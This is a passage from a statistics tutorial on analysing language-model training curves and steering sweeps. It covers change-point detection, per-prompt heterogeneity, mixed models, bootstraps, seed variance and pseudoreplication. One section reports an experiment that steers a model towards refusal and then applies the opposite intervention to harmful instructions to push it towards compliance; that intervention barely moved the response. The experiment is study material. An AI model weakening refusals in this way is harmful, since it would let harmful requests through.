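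PELT (pruned exact linear time) finds the best segmentation without trying every possible one. It stores the lowest cost up to each checkpoint, computed from the stored costs of earlier ones, and discards segment starting points that can no longer be best. Treating the first six checkpoints as one segment gives a cost of 197.5, while splitting off the sixth gives 10 plus one penalty, or 28.4. The difference is larger than another penalty, so no segment that starts at checkpoint 1 and continues past checkpoint 6 can be part of the best solution. Speed hardly matters with only dozens of checkpoints, but the same search can handle series with many thousands of steps.

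These methods assume flat segments. *Change-Point Detection via Piecewise Linear Fitting Using MIP* (Narula, Dey and Xie, 2026) fits straight lines instead, so a change can be a jump, a change in slope or both. The method finds the exact best fit and can handle uneven spacing, but the researcher has to choose the number of segments.

### Confidence sets for the position

PELT returns positions without any measure of uncertainty. Two methods supply one:

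- **SMUCE** (simultaneous multiscale change-point estimator) considers all step functions that fit the data acceptably on every stretch where they are flat. It selects the smallest number of steps for which such a function exists. The positions that the acceptable functions allow form the confidence set. The chance of reporting too many changes is at most a chosen level, such as 5%.
- **Narrowest significance pursuit** looks for the shortest stretches that a single level cannot fit. Each of these must contain a change, and the chance that even one of them does not is at most 5%. The method also works with straight lines in place of flat levels.

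In the invented series, a single level fitted to checkpoints 5 and 6 would be at least 7.5 points, or 3.75 standard deviations, from one of them. For checkpoints 6 and 7, the gap would be at least 3.5 standard deviations. Both gaps exceed 3.3 standard deviations, a limit that allows for all 55 possible stretches of the series. Narrowest significance pursuit would therefore report a change between checkpoints 5 and 6 and another between 6 and 7. SMUCE would also fit at least two steps.

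Both conclusions are correct if the true curve is made of flat steps, but if the score rose smoothly, the two changes are parts of one rise.

### A jump or a steep curve?

A logistic curve fits the invented series better than a model with one jump or two. Its squared error is 20, compared with 212 for one jump and 25 for two. It also has only four parameters, while the two-jump model has five (three levels and two positions). The fitted curve's midpoint is at checkpoint 6, and the middle 80% of the rise takes about one and a half intervals between checkpoints.

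This result depends entirely on checkpoint 6. Without it, a single jump and a logistic curve whose middle 80% takes two full intervals both have a squared error of 25. No statistical method can distinguish a jump from a rise that fits into the gap between two checkpoints. The researcher can only report an upper limit on the width of the rise, or save more checkpoints. Chen and colleagues retrained their models partly because the public checkpoints were too far apart.

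There are also theoretical reasons to expect a smooth curve. Muşat and colleagues treat training as a continuous process in which all three parameters change smoothly. The parameter for the earlier head changes at a rate proportional to the matching parameter, so it stays nearly constant until the matching parameter has grown, then changes sharply but without a jump. The rise in the prefix-matching score is sharper still because a model converts raw attention scores into shares that sum to 1. If one raw score rises steadily while the others stay fixed, its share follows a logistic curve. A sharp rise in the prefix-matching score is therefore compatible with steady learning.

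A change that looks abrupt overall can also consist of gradual changes in individual components. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads gradually developed induction-like behaviour, and only their combined effect looked abrupt.

Physicists use "phase transition" in a stricter sense, for a point at which a quantity stops being a smooth function of the variable that controls it. *Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) derives such points in a simplified attention model, using a standard but unproven assumption from statistical physics. The points appear as the amount of training data grows, in the limit where the dataset and the model's dimension both become infinite. In ordinary training, the model usually sees more data as it takes more steps, so a sudden change over time may partly reflect how much data the model needs. But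 a curve of scores from a finite network cannot establish a phase transition in this sense.

### Uneven checkpoints and logarithmic axes

Aoyama and Wilcox saved their own models at 0.5 million tokens, at each doubling up to 256 million, and then every 0.5 billion up to 10 billion. If the score first exceeds the limit at the 64 million checkpoint, the true crossing lies between 32 and 64 million tokens. If it first exceeds the limit at 5 billion, the crossing lies between 4.5 and 5 billion, an interval that is wider in tokens but much narrower relative to the date. Reports should therefore give the date as an interval.

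CUSUM, and PELT with flat segments, use only the order of the checkpoints, so a logarithmic axis doesn't change their results, but the spacing of the checkpoints does. If a score rose at a constant rate per token, its increase from one checkpoint to the next would double each time during the early phase and stay constant from 0.5 billion tokens onwards. Plotted against checkpoint number, the score would curve upwards and then suddenly follow a straight line. Fits of slopes or logistic curves should use the actual number of tokens or training steps.

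The axis also changes how abrupt a rise looks. A rise between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens takes up a quarter of a linear axis from 0 to 10 billion, but only 7% of a logarithmic axis from 0.5 million to 10 billion. An earlier rise, between 32 and 64 million tokens, looks more abrupt on the linear axis, where it takes up 0.3% of the width instead of 7%. Calling a rise "abrupt" therefore needs a stated measure, such as the number of tokens over which the score makes the middle 80% of its rise, or the factor by which the token count grows over that interval.

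Tokens and steps are not interchangeable either. Aoyama and Wilcox found that batch size, the amount of text per update, affects how many tokens a model has trained on when the abrupt change occurs. Two runs with different batch sizes could therefore change at the same step but at different token counts.

### Neighbouring checkpoints share a history

The calculations above assume that noise is independent across checkpoints. But training towards each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, so a run that happens to be ahead at one checkpoint will probably be ahead at the next. The resulting slow drift can look like a change in level.

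Suppose the noise at neighbouring checkpoints has a correlation of 0.7, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further step. In a long series, the true standard error of a segment's mean is then about 2.4 times the one calculated by assuming independent noise. Researchers often estimate σ from the differences between neighbouring values so that a jump doesn't inflate it, but here that estimate is 55% of the true value. Together, the two errors make the CUSUM statistic about 4.3 times too large, so a calculated statistic of 8 should be less than 2.

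To correct for this, an analyst can estimate the correlation on stretches without a visible change and raise the critical value or the penalty accordingly. The estimate is rarely good when the series is short. After such a correction, the smaller of the two changes in the invented series would be in doubt, but the overall rise would not.

### Separate runs as replicates

Analyzing one training run can show only that this run changed. The training run is the unit of replication for a claim about when induction heads form in a type of model. The simplest analysis is to fit a logistic curve to each run and treat the fitted midpoints and widths as the data. If a run has not changed by its last checkpoint, its time of change is censored, and leaving out that run would make the average time too early.

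Researchers should fit each run separately before averaging. If five runs each jump at a different time, their average climbs in five small steps, which can look like one gradual rise. The same applies to axes other than training time, such as dataset size. Catteau and colleagues trained BERT language models on datasets of different sizes and plotted averages over five runs, so readers can't tell from the averages alone how sharply the change occurs in each series of models.

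The best way to test an intervention is to compare runs with the same seed. The researcher trains one model normally, one without the influential samples and one without an equal number of random samples, then calculates how far the midpoint moves. Chen and colleagues matched their runs well by using the original Pythia seeds and data order. However, their check across seeds covers only the ranking of influential samples, so it doesn't show how much the timing of the change, or the delay, varies between runs. Agreement across four model sizes and two kinds of head makes the direction of the effect convincing, but its size for a new seed remains uncertain.

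Starting several runs from one checkpoint takes less compute than training each from scratch, but those runs share everything that happened before they split. They can show what an intervention does from that point on. Estimating when the abrupt change happens in new models requires runs that start from different initial weights, and the number of runs needed depends on how much the timing varies between them.

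## When prompts respond differently: how an average curve can mislead

Children who see a dog and an unfamiliar object and hear the word "dax" usually take it to mean the unfamiliar object, because the dog already has a name. In *Repetition Without Exclusivity*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small language models trained only on transcripts of speech to children acquire this bias, called mutual exclusivity. The models did not acquire it, and naming an object generally made them more likely to repeat that name.

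In one experiment, the dose was the number of times the text named one of two familiar objects, from zero to three. The response was the log-probability of the named noun as the next word minus that of the other noun. Cacioli trained models of three sizes for 5, 10 or 20 passes through the transcripts, which makes nine conditions. In each condition, five noun pairs were tested on each of five models trained with different seeds, which gives 25 "item–seed pairs".

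The response had a significant rising trend in all nine conditions. These are four of them:

| Model size and training passes | Item–seed pairs that rose at every step | Kendall's tau | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 5 | 25 of 25 | 0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Medium, 20 | 15 of 25 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Large, 10 | 15 of 25 | 0.39 | below 0.001 |
| Large, 20 | 12 of 25 | 0.32 | below 0.001 |

The first and third conditions have the same tau, although every item–seed pair rose throughout in one and only 15 of 25 did in the other. The p-values match a Kendall test that pools all 100 values in a condition (25 pairs at four doses) as if they were unrelated. In such a test, differences in starting level between pairs lower tau, so it can be as low as 0.39 even when every individual curve rises.

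Cacioli computed the log-probabilities directly rather than sampling text, so sampling noise can't explain why 13 curves in the last row failed to rise throughout for those models and sentences. Cacioli's explanation is that the best models have learned that speakers eventually change the subject, so further repetitions add less. But a curve with shrinking gains still rises. In this condition, the first repetition failed to raise the response in 40% of the item–seed pairs, which make up 10 of the 13 exceptions. A change of subject after several repetitions could explain only the other three.

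### Inputs that steering moves the wrong way

Steering experiments show even larger differences between inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, gave two chat models multiple-choice questions from 40 datasets, each about one behaviour. At seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, they measured the model's preference, in logits, for the answer that showed the behaviour. They then fitted a straight line to the results for each question.

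The slopes varied widely within each dataset. In several datasets almost half of them were negative, so steering had the opposite of its intended effect on those questions. Some datasets had two clusters of slopes, sometimes with one below zero. Part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels when computing the vectors.

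Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the test on 36 of the datasets with Llama 2 7B. Steering shifted the response in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. This happened less often when the activation differences used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. These responses are also logits, so sampling noise cannot explain the reversals.

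An average slope does not show whether some questions respond in the opposite direction. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) ranks datasets by the slope of the mean curve, which equals the mean of the individual slopes. A mean slope of 1 could come from a dataset in which every question has a slope of 1, or from one in which two thirds have a slope of 2 and one third have a slope of −1. Braun therefore also reports the share of questions that steering moved the wrong way.

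Other inputs respond only to strong steering. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts showed no meaningful shift at standard strengths. A strength of 8 shifted nearly all of them, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested each prompt at every whole-number dose and recorded the lowest dose that changed the response as intended, which gives each prompt its own threshold.

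*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) attributes these differences to the mixture of concepts in each input. On this account, the effect on a single input is hard to predict, but the average effect is still measurable. Measuring it is enough to support a claim about the average, but the average curve can have a very different shape from the individual curves.

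### Four switches that average to a straight line

Suppose four prompts each switch from 0 to 100 at a different dose.

| Dose | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Prompt D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 75 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The average is a straight line with an R² of 1, and segmented regression would find no breakpoint, yet no individual prompt responds gradually. Adding prompts with the same spread of thresholds would only make the estimate of the line more precise.

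If prompt i switches on at its own threshold θᵢ, the average response at dose d, as a share of the maximum, is

F(d) = (number of prompts with θᵢ ≤ d) / n.

The average curve therefore describes how the thresholds are distributed. Evenly spread thresholds give a straight line, and a bell-shaped distribution gives an S-shaped curve. The average jumps only if many prompts switch at nearly the same dose.

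Psychologists have known about this problem for decades. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites a warning by the psychologist W. K. Estes that an infinite variety of individual curves can produce the same mean curve. If people discover a rule suddenly but at different times, their average score rises smoothly. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes four learning tasks in which the average curves were smooth and fitted a simple formula well. However, a smooth curve best described only 14 to 22% of individual learners, and the others improved in steps.

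The problem also affects the ablation study by Ahmad and colleagues, in which the contributions of later components changed almost linearly as the researchers removed more of a signal. Each point was a mean over several hundred pairs of statements. If a component switched at a different dose for each pair, and these doses were evenly spread, the mean would still be a straight line. The means are therefore stronger evidence against a switch at one shared dose than against switches at many different doses. Plotting a curve for each pair would help distinguish a proportional response from scattered switches.

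In trait dosing, an average score of 50 could mean that the model is moderately humorous on every question, or that it is very humorous on half of them and completely serious on the rest. A user who asks for moderate intensity probably wants the first.

### Shapes that no prompt shows

Averaging can also hide peaks. Suppose each of four prompts scores 80 at one dose and 20 at all others, with the first prompt peaking at dose 1, the second at dose 2 and so on. The average is 20 at dose 0, 35 at doses 1 to 4, and 20 at dose 5, so it plateaus at a score that no prompt produces. Peaks at different doses are plausible in steering, because in the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues the strength at which a token's probability peaks depends on the prompt.

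The average can also plateau when scores rise on some prompts and fall on others. If scores rise from 50 to 90 on half the prompts and fall from 50 to 10 on the other half at the same rate, the average stays at 50. With enough prompts, an equivalence test would correctly establish that the average is flat, although the intervention changes the score on every prompt by 40 points.

The average curve can even rise and then fall when no single prompt's curve does. Suppose half the prompts jump from 0 to 100 at dose 1 and stay there, while the rest stay at 100 until they drop to 0 at dose 4. The average is 50 at dose 0, 100 at doses 1 to 3 and 50 at dose 4.

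Some conclusions from an average carry over to individual prompts. If no prompt's curve ever falls, the average cannot fall either, so a reliable fall in the average proves that at least some prompts' curves fall. A rise in the average, however, does not rule out falls in individual curves, even in many of them.

### Mixed models with a slope or threshold for each prompt

A mixed model estimates an average curve and how much individual prompts differ from it. For straight lines, the response of prompt i at dose dⱼ is

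yᵢⱼ = β₀ + bᵢ + (β₁ + cᵢ)dⱼ + εᵢⱼ.

Here β₀ and β₁ are the average intercept and slope, bᵢ and cᵢ are prompt i's departures from them, and εᵢⱼ is noise with standard deviation σ. If the slopes are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, the share of prompts with a positive slope is Φ(β₁/τ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For example, if β₁ = 1 and τ = 1, 84% of prompts have a positive slope and 16% have a negative one.

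Leaving out cᵢ, as researchers often do, gives every prompt the same slope. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, a study of moral dilemmas. They measured how much more likely Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct became to choose the rule-breaking action when a dilemma included extra context, such as the benefits of breaking the rule. They then steered the model to strengthen or weaken this shift, using the same 32 dilemmas at each of 11 strengths from −5 to 5. For context about benefits, the shift grew by 0.022 in probability per unit of strength (95% interval 0.018 to 0.026).

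If slopes differ between n prompts, the standard error of the average slope is

√[(τ² + σ²/Σ(dⱼ − d̄)²) / n],

where d̄ is the average dose. A model without cᵢ treats differences in slope as independent noise at each dose, which makes the calculated standard error too small. For these 11 strengths, it could be too small by a factor of up to √11, or 3.3. Even in that worst case, the interval would run from about 0.009 to 0.035, so the conclusion that steering works on average is safe.

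Whether steering works on nearly every dilemma is less certain. Sauter and Schirmer computed their intervals with a bootstrap, which they describe as "scenario-level" in one place and "parametric" in another. Resampling whole scenarios would include the differences in slope between them. In that case, the narrow interval implies that τ is at most about 0.012, so steering would move no more than about 3% of dilemmas the wrong way if slopes are normally distributed. A parametric bootstrap would leave those differences out, because it simulates data from the fitted model, which has only one slope. Then τ could be as large as 0.038, and steering could move up to 28% of dilemmas the wrong way. A plot of the 32 individual slopes would settle this and show whether they form two clusters, as some of Tan and colleagues' did. If they do, the formula Φ(β₁/τ) is unreliable because it assumes a single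 normal distribution.

For switches and S-shaped curves, the model can give each prompt its own threshold:

yᵢⱼ = L + (U − L) / (1 + e^(−(dⱼ − θᵢ)/w)) + εᵢⱼ,

where L and U are the lower and upper limits, w sets how gradual each prompt's rise is, and the thresholds θᵢ vary with standard deviation s. *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* fitted a similar curve separately to each picture pair that each participant had to memorise. A mixed model fits all the curves together, so prompts with few or noisy answers draw on information from the rest.

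The average curve depends on both w and s. Its total spread, expressed as a standard deviation, is

√(s² + π²w²/3).

A spread of 1.5 doses in the average curve could come from gradual prompts that share a threshold (s = 0, w = 0.83) or from sudden switches whose thresholds vary by 1.5 doses (s = 1.5, w close to 0). The two average curves look almost the same, but the individual curves differ. The middle 80% of a gradual prompt's rise takes 3.6 doses, while a sudden switch happens between two neighbouring doses. Individual curves can distinguish the two cases if the tested doses are close enough together.

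The response at a single dose cannot show whether prompts differ in threshold or in effect size. Pinto found a similar problem when comparing steering in chat with steering in agents. At one dose per model, steering had nearly the same effect in both settings, with agent-to-chat ratios of 1.00 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.04 for Qwen2.5-7B. But the midpoint of the full curve was 1.0 units higher in the agent setting than in chat for Llama, and 12.4 units lower for Qwen.

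### Resampling whole prompts

A mixed model requires assumptions about the shape of the curves and how they vary. A prompt-level bootstrap makes fewer assumptions. It works like the bootstrap for the largest drop between two doses, except that the researcher does not flatten the curve first:

1. Put the scores for each prompt in one row, with one column per dose.
2. Draw n rows at random with replacement. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
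3. Average each column and recompute the quantity of interest, such as a slope, a breakpoint or the height of a peak.
4. Repeat several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

In each repetition, the new average at dose j is

ȳⱼ* = (1/n) Σ mᵢyᵢⱼ,

where mᵢ is the number of times prompt i was drawn. The same mᵢ applies at every dose, so each prompt's curve stays intact. If the researcher sampled several answers per prompt, these must also stay together.

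Keeping curves intact is useful only if the researcher ran the same prompts at every dose. The variance of the difference between the averages at doses j and k is then

(sⱼ² + sₖ² − 2rsⱼsₖ) / n,

where sⱼ and sₖ are the standard deviations across prompts and r is the correlation between their scores at the two doses. With 50 prompts, a standard deviation of 20 points at each dose and r = 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 1.8 points. If the researcher used different prompts at each dose, r would be zero and the standard error would be 4 points. Matching the precision of the first design would then take five times as many prompts per dose. Different prompts would also make individual curves impossible to plot, and an unusually easy set at one dose could create a peak.

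Discarding answers can undo this design. Pinto planned to use 200 items per sweep and bootstrapped the results by resampling items 10,000 times, keeping each item's chat and agent answers together. But the curve fits excluded incoherent answers, and in one of the sweeps that passed Pinto's quality checks, only 8 paired items remained at one dose. The answers at different doses then come from different sets of prompts, and the bootstrap cannot correct for that.

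Each row should be one unit of replication. For a claim about new nouns in Cacioli's study, that is the pair of nouns, and there are only five, too few for a reliable bootstrap. Even if the average slope were positive for all five, a one-sided sign test would give a p-value of 1/32, or 0.03, far weaker evidence than the published p-values suggest. (How to count seeds is a separate problem.)

A prompt-level bootstrap cannot reveal switches in individual prompts that averaging hides. With hundreds of prompts like the four in the table, it would produce a narrow band around a straight line. That band would describe the average accurately but give no information about the shape of each prompt's curve.

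### Counting the prompts that show the shape

The most direct check is to classify each prompt's curve, report the share that shows the claimed shape, and compare that share with what noise alone would produce. With four doses, 1 in 24 flat, noisy curves will rise at every step by chance. That would be about one of Cacioli's 25 item–seed pairs, far fewer than even the lowest observed count of 12.

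When answers are sampled, noise also hides real rises. Suppose every prompt truly rises by the same amount at each of three steps, and that this amount is twice the standard error of a single score. Only about 77% of the measured curves will then rise at every step. Let a be this detection rate, f the rate at which prompts without the shape appear to show it, and q the observed share. The estimated true share is

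π = (q − f) / (a − f).

If 48% of prompts rose at every step in such an experiment, and all prompts without a true rise were flat, the estimate would be (0.48 − 0.04)/(0.77 − 0.04), or about 60%. For more complex shapes, the researcher can estimate a and f by simulating curves with and without the shape, adding realistic noise and classifying them by the same rule.

Noise exaggerates the number of reversed prompts in the same way. If every prompt has a true slope of 1 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, about 16% of prompts will have a negative estimated slope and look reversed when none is. Subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimated slopes gives an estimate of the true variance. A simple check is to split the repeated answers to each prompt into two halves and see whether the same prompts look reversed in both.

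### Claims about the average, most prompts and every prompt

| Claim | Suitable analysis | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| The average response rises | Prompt-level bootstrap, or a mixed model with a slope for each prompt | A confidence interval for the average slope that lies above zero |
| Most prompts rise | Share of rising prompts, corrected for noise | A lower confidence limit above 50% |
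| Every prompt rises | A separate curve and test for each prompt | A reliable rise for every tested prompt, and a low upper limit on the share of exceptions among new ones |

Before the experiment, Cacioli specified that more than 50% of the item–seed pairs in each condition should rise at every step. Eight of the nine conditions met this criterion, two of them with only 15 of 25 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for 15 of 25 would run from about 41% to 77%, so that result does not establish that most such pairs rise. A one-sided p-value below 0.05 would require at least 18 of 25, which six conditions reached.

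A claim about every prompt is harder to support. In three of Cacioli's conditions, all 25 item–seed pairs rose at every step. The measurements contain no sampling noise, so the claim holds for those 25. For new pairs, the upper 95% limit on the share of exceptions is still about 11%, and this assumes that the pairs are independent, which is again generous.

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, makes a similar distinction for models between describing an individual case and generalising to a population. Trott notes that prompts could add another dimension to that population, which would make it harder to define. A researcher who claims that "most prompts" respond in some way should therefore say which prompts they mean and how they chose the ones they tested. Three hundred rewordings of one question can give a precise estimate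 for rewordings of that question, but they count as a single case if the claim is about questions in general.

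## When repeated runs disagree: how to count seeds

Repeating a sweep with a new seed sometimes changes the shape of the curve. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) ran dose sweeps on exam questions and on refusal with eight seeds each, and in some sweeps half the curves rose and half fell. The conclusions such curves support depend on what the seed changed and what the researcher counts as a repetition.

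### Ten doses and eight seeds

Zhang had Qwen3-4B answer humanities and STEM exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. Each question also had an altered version with the correct option and a wrong one swapped. The response is the logit of the originally correct letter minus the average logit of the other three letters. Swapping the options should lower it, and the intervention is meant to restore it by adding directions at up to eight attention heads. Zhang tested ten doses from −1 to 2, where 1 is the fitted strength. For each seed, Zhang drew 24 questions, selected the heads and fitted their strengths on 12 of them, and measured the curve on the other 12.

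A curve passed if Spearman's correlation between dose and response was at least 0.95. These are the humanities results for three ways of selecting the heads:

| Selection method | Seeds that passed | Mean correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver-OMP | 3 of 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Coverage-Driver | 5 of 8 | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Top-k | 2 of 8 | 0.89 | 0.07 |

Driver-OMP passed more often than Top-k, but Top-k did better on the other columns. None of eight values can be more than about 2.5 standard deviations from their mean, so every Top-k curve had a correlation above 0.7. Driver-OMP's standard deviation is too large for eight numbers between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.60, so at least one of its correlations must be negative, which means that curve tended to fall. A pass count treats that curve and one with a correlation of 0.94 as equal failures.

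Zhang computed the directions for these results from the two versions of each test question, which a user would not have for a new question. When Zhang instead used one average direction per head from the fitting questions, four STEM seeds had a correlation of at least 0.95 and four had one of −0.95 or below, with each selection method. The mean correlation was about zero, although every curve was almost perfectly ordered. This may be because the average direction mainly favours whichever answer letters were more often correct among the fitting questions. Whether this raises or lowers the response would then depend on the test questions.

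### What the rank correlation ignores

A curve can pass Zhang's test without being monotone. For example, if the response over ten doses rises at every step except the last, where it falls below the previous two values, the correlation is still 0.96.

The correlation also ignores the size of the effect. In another experiment, Zhang steered Qwen3-1.7B towards refusal, using pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. Zhang measured the response as the average log-probability of words that often begin a refusal, such as "Sorry", minus that of words that often begin a compliant answer, such as "Sure". All 48 curves (eight seeds, three selection methods and two kinds of direction) had a correlation of exactly 1.

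Zhang then applied the opposite intervention to the harmful instructions, which should have moved the response towards its value on the harmless ones. To pass, it had to end at least twice as far from its starting point as from that value. None of the 48 interventions passed. The average ratio of the two distances was between 0.07 and 0.15, so the response hardly moved. (The negative doses in the sweep don't test this, because they start from the harmless instructions.)

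The intended direction had little effect either. At dose 1, an average of 77% to 93% of the gap between harmless and harmful instructions remained. The perfect correlations do not reflect how small the effect was, so researchers should also report the total change for each seed.

### What a new seed changes

| What the seed changes | What repeated runs can support |
|---|---|
| Initial weights and data order in pretraining | A claim about models trained in this way |
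| Initial adapter weights and data order in fine-tuning | A claim about fine-tuned versions of one base model |
| Examples or random choices used to fit the intervention | A claim about the fitting method in one model |
| Sampling of answers | A claim about one model's average behaviour on the tested prompts |

Zhang never retrained the models. In the exam experiments, a new seed changed both the fitting questions and the test questions, so we can't tell which caused the disagreement. In the refusal experiment, each seed reshuffled the same 20 pairs of instructions, so any two seeds shared about half of their test pairs on average. The agreement between seeds shows that the ordering doesn't depend on how Zhang split those pairs, but it is weaker evidence that the ordering would hold for new instructions.

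Some studies isolate one source of variation. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) draws five training subsets for each concept and keeps the initialisation seed and steering strength fixed. It reports the spread beside the average gain, because a method that never works can also have a small spread. *Topological Steering* (2026) instead keeps the data split fixed and repeats the fitting procedure with five seeds. The 95% interval for its average gain is above zero, which supports the method for that model and split.

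A vector fitted to more examples varies less, but researchers' measurements can understate how much it still varies. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) considers a vector that is the mean activation on concept examples minus the mean on N random examples. It proves that the variance falls in proportion to 1/N if the concept examples stay the same. Using new concept examples each time would add variance that a larger N cannot reduce. Braun compared vectors fitted to random subsets of 500 pairs with the vector fitted to all 500. The similarity must reach 1 as the subset approaches the full set, so this check overstates how closely a vector fitted to 500 new pairs would match the original.

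A seed may also fail because of the rule used to choose a direction. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of networks that represent fluids, one rule failed on two of five main seeds. On one of those two, it had picked a direction with less than half the spread of an available alternative, and the response was weak and non-monotone. Another rule failed on different seeds. At least one of the two rules found a working direction for each of the five seeds, but neither found one for any of six controls. This analysis was done after the failures were known, so it suggests an explanation but does not confirm one.

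To study training, Trott used nine seeds at each of four sizes of Pythia, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Trott measured how strongly attention heads attend to the preceding token, and computed the onset, slope and peak of this measure for each seed before comparing sizes. Larger models had an earlier onset, steeper slope and higher peak. The heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in every model, but their layer varied more between seeds than their timing did. Claims about when a component forms may therefore generalise better than claims about where it is.

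### Three fine-tuning runs

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration three times, changing only the seed. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. All three trained models answered the same questions and always chose the most probable token, so the differences came from training.

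They describe this variation as roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points from using a limited set of questions. If ±3.4 is a 95% margin, the standard error is about 1.7 points, and the standard deviation between runs is about 2.5 times that. With only three runs, this ratio is very uncertain, because the 95% interval for the standard deviation between runs is 2.3 to 27.7 points.

Because of this result, Kirouane and Petrocheilos withdrew five conclusions based on single runs. They calculate that 90% power would require about 11 seeds per condition to detect an effect of 6.3 points and about 40 to detect one of 3.2. One 6.9-point difference between training recipes did hold up (p = 0.0008), because they estimated it from 15 separately trained models. An effect smaller than the range between seeds can therefore still be well established.

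Seed variation also depends on which response is measured. The typical length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words in all three runs, while the share of answers without the requested final line ranged from 3% to 41%. The run with the lowest accuracy had the highest share of these answers, so part of its drop in accuracy may be due to formatting. Researchers need to estimate seed variance separately for each response they report.

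### Choices that seeds do not cover

A circuit is a small set of connections between components that accounts for some behaviour. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the circuits found by common methods depend on the data and the settings. They studied GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B without retraining them.

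Researchers measured the effect of each connection in GPT-2 Small exactly and found that the effect's standard deviation across prompts was often about half its mean. With a faster approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. They then resampled the prompts 100 times and searched for the circuit again each time. The overlap between two circuits averaged 0.56, where overlap is the number of connections they share divided by the total number of distinct connections in the two circuits. Two circuits of 20 connections with this overlap would share about 14.

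Changing the method had a larger effect. For one task in the instruction-tuned Llama, two settings of the same method gave circuits with 28 and 10 connections, of which only 3 were shared. Yet the circuits failed to reproduce the model's answer on 19% and 20% of prompts, respectively. More prompts or seeds would not settle which setting to use, so a researcher can only run the reasonable alternatives and report how much the result changes.

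This matters for sweeps because researchers often choose a component first and vary its dose afterwards. Méloux and colleagues also varied the amount of noise used to corrupt the prompts, and the circuit changed with it. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resamples.

### The variance of an average over seeds and prompts

Suppose a researcher tests S seeds on the same P prompts at one dose. The variance of the overall average is

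Var(ȳ) = σ_S²/S + σ_P²/P + σ_SP²/(SP),

where σ_S is the standard deviation between seeds, σ_P is the standard deviation between prompts, and σ_SP covers differences in how individual seeds respond to individual prompts, including noise from sampled answers. Adding prompts reduces the last two terms but leaves σ_S²/S unchanged.

With σ_S = 4 and σ_P = σ_SP = 20 points, the standard errors are:

| Seeds | Prompts | Standard error (points) |
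|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1.4 |

Ten seeds with 100 prompts each are about as precise as three seeds with 1,000, and they need a third as many evaluations.

In practice, the researcher must also estimate σ_S from the same few seeds, so the confidence interval uses the t distribution instead of the usual 1.96. For three seeds the multiplier is 4.30. If their averages have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% interval is

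±4.30 × 4/√3 = ±9.9 points.

If that spread comes from the seeds, adding prompts will not narrow the interval. With the same standard deviation, the interval would be ±5.0 points for five seeds, ±3.3 for eight and ±1.9 for twenty.

A claim about a curve's shape can be much more precise than a claim about its level. Suppose three seeds score 50, 54 and 58 at the lowest dose and 58, 61 and 67 at the highest. The starting scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, but the rises are 8, 7 and 9 points, with a standard deviation of only 1. Subtracting each seed's starting score removes the differences in level between seeds, so the interval for the average rise is 8 ± 2.5 points.

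### Pseudoreplication

Counting dependent measurements as independent repetitions is called pseudoreplication. It makes standard errors and p-values too small.

In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models to list animals and recorded how often the models switched between categories, for example from farm animals to sea animals. They generated 100 lists per model with different sampling seeds. They also fitted a steering direction for switching and compared it with random directions of the same strength.

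Their appendix treats each seed as one unit of replication, but for the steering comparison they pooled the switches and non-switches from all the lists into one Fisher's exact test. That test assumes the steps from one animal to the next are independent. Gemma-2-9B named about 36 animals per list, so 100 lists contribute roughly 3,500 steps. If the m steps in a list have an average correlation of r, the true variance of the switch rate is about 1 + (m − 1)r times the variance calculated under independence. With m = 35 and r = 0.1, the true standard error is 2.1 times as large as the test assumes.

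The largest effects would still be clear if each list counted once. Steering raised Gemma's switch rate from 0.29 to 0.70. Even if the rate varied between lists with a standard deviation of 0.2, this difference would be about 14 standard errors. Weaker effects in other layers are less certain. The simplest remedy is to compute one switch rate per list and compare the lists. All the lists still come from a single prompt, so even 1,000 of them could not show that the direction works for other kinds of search.

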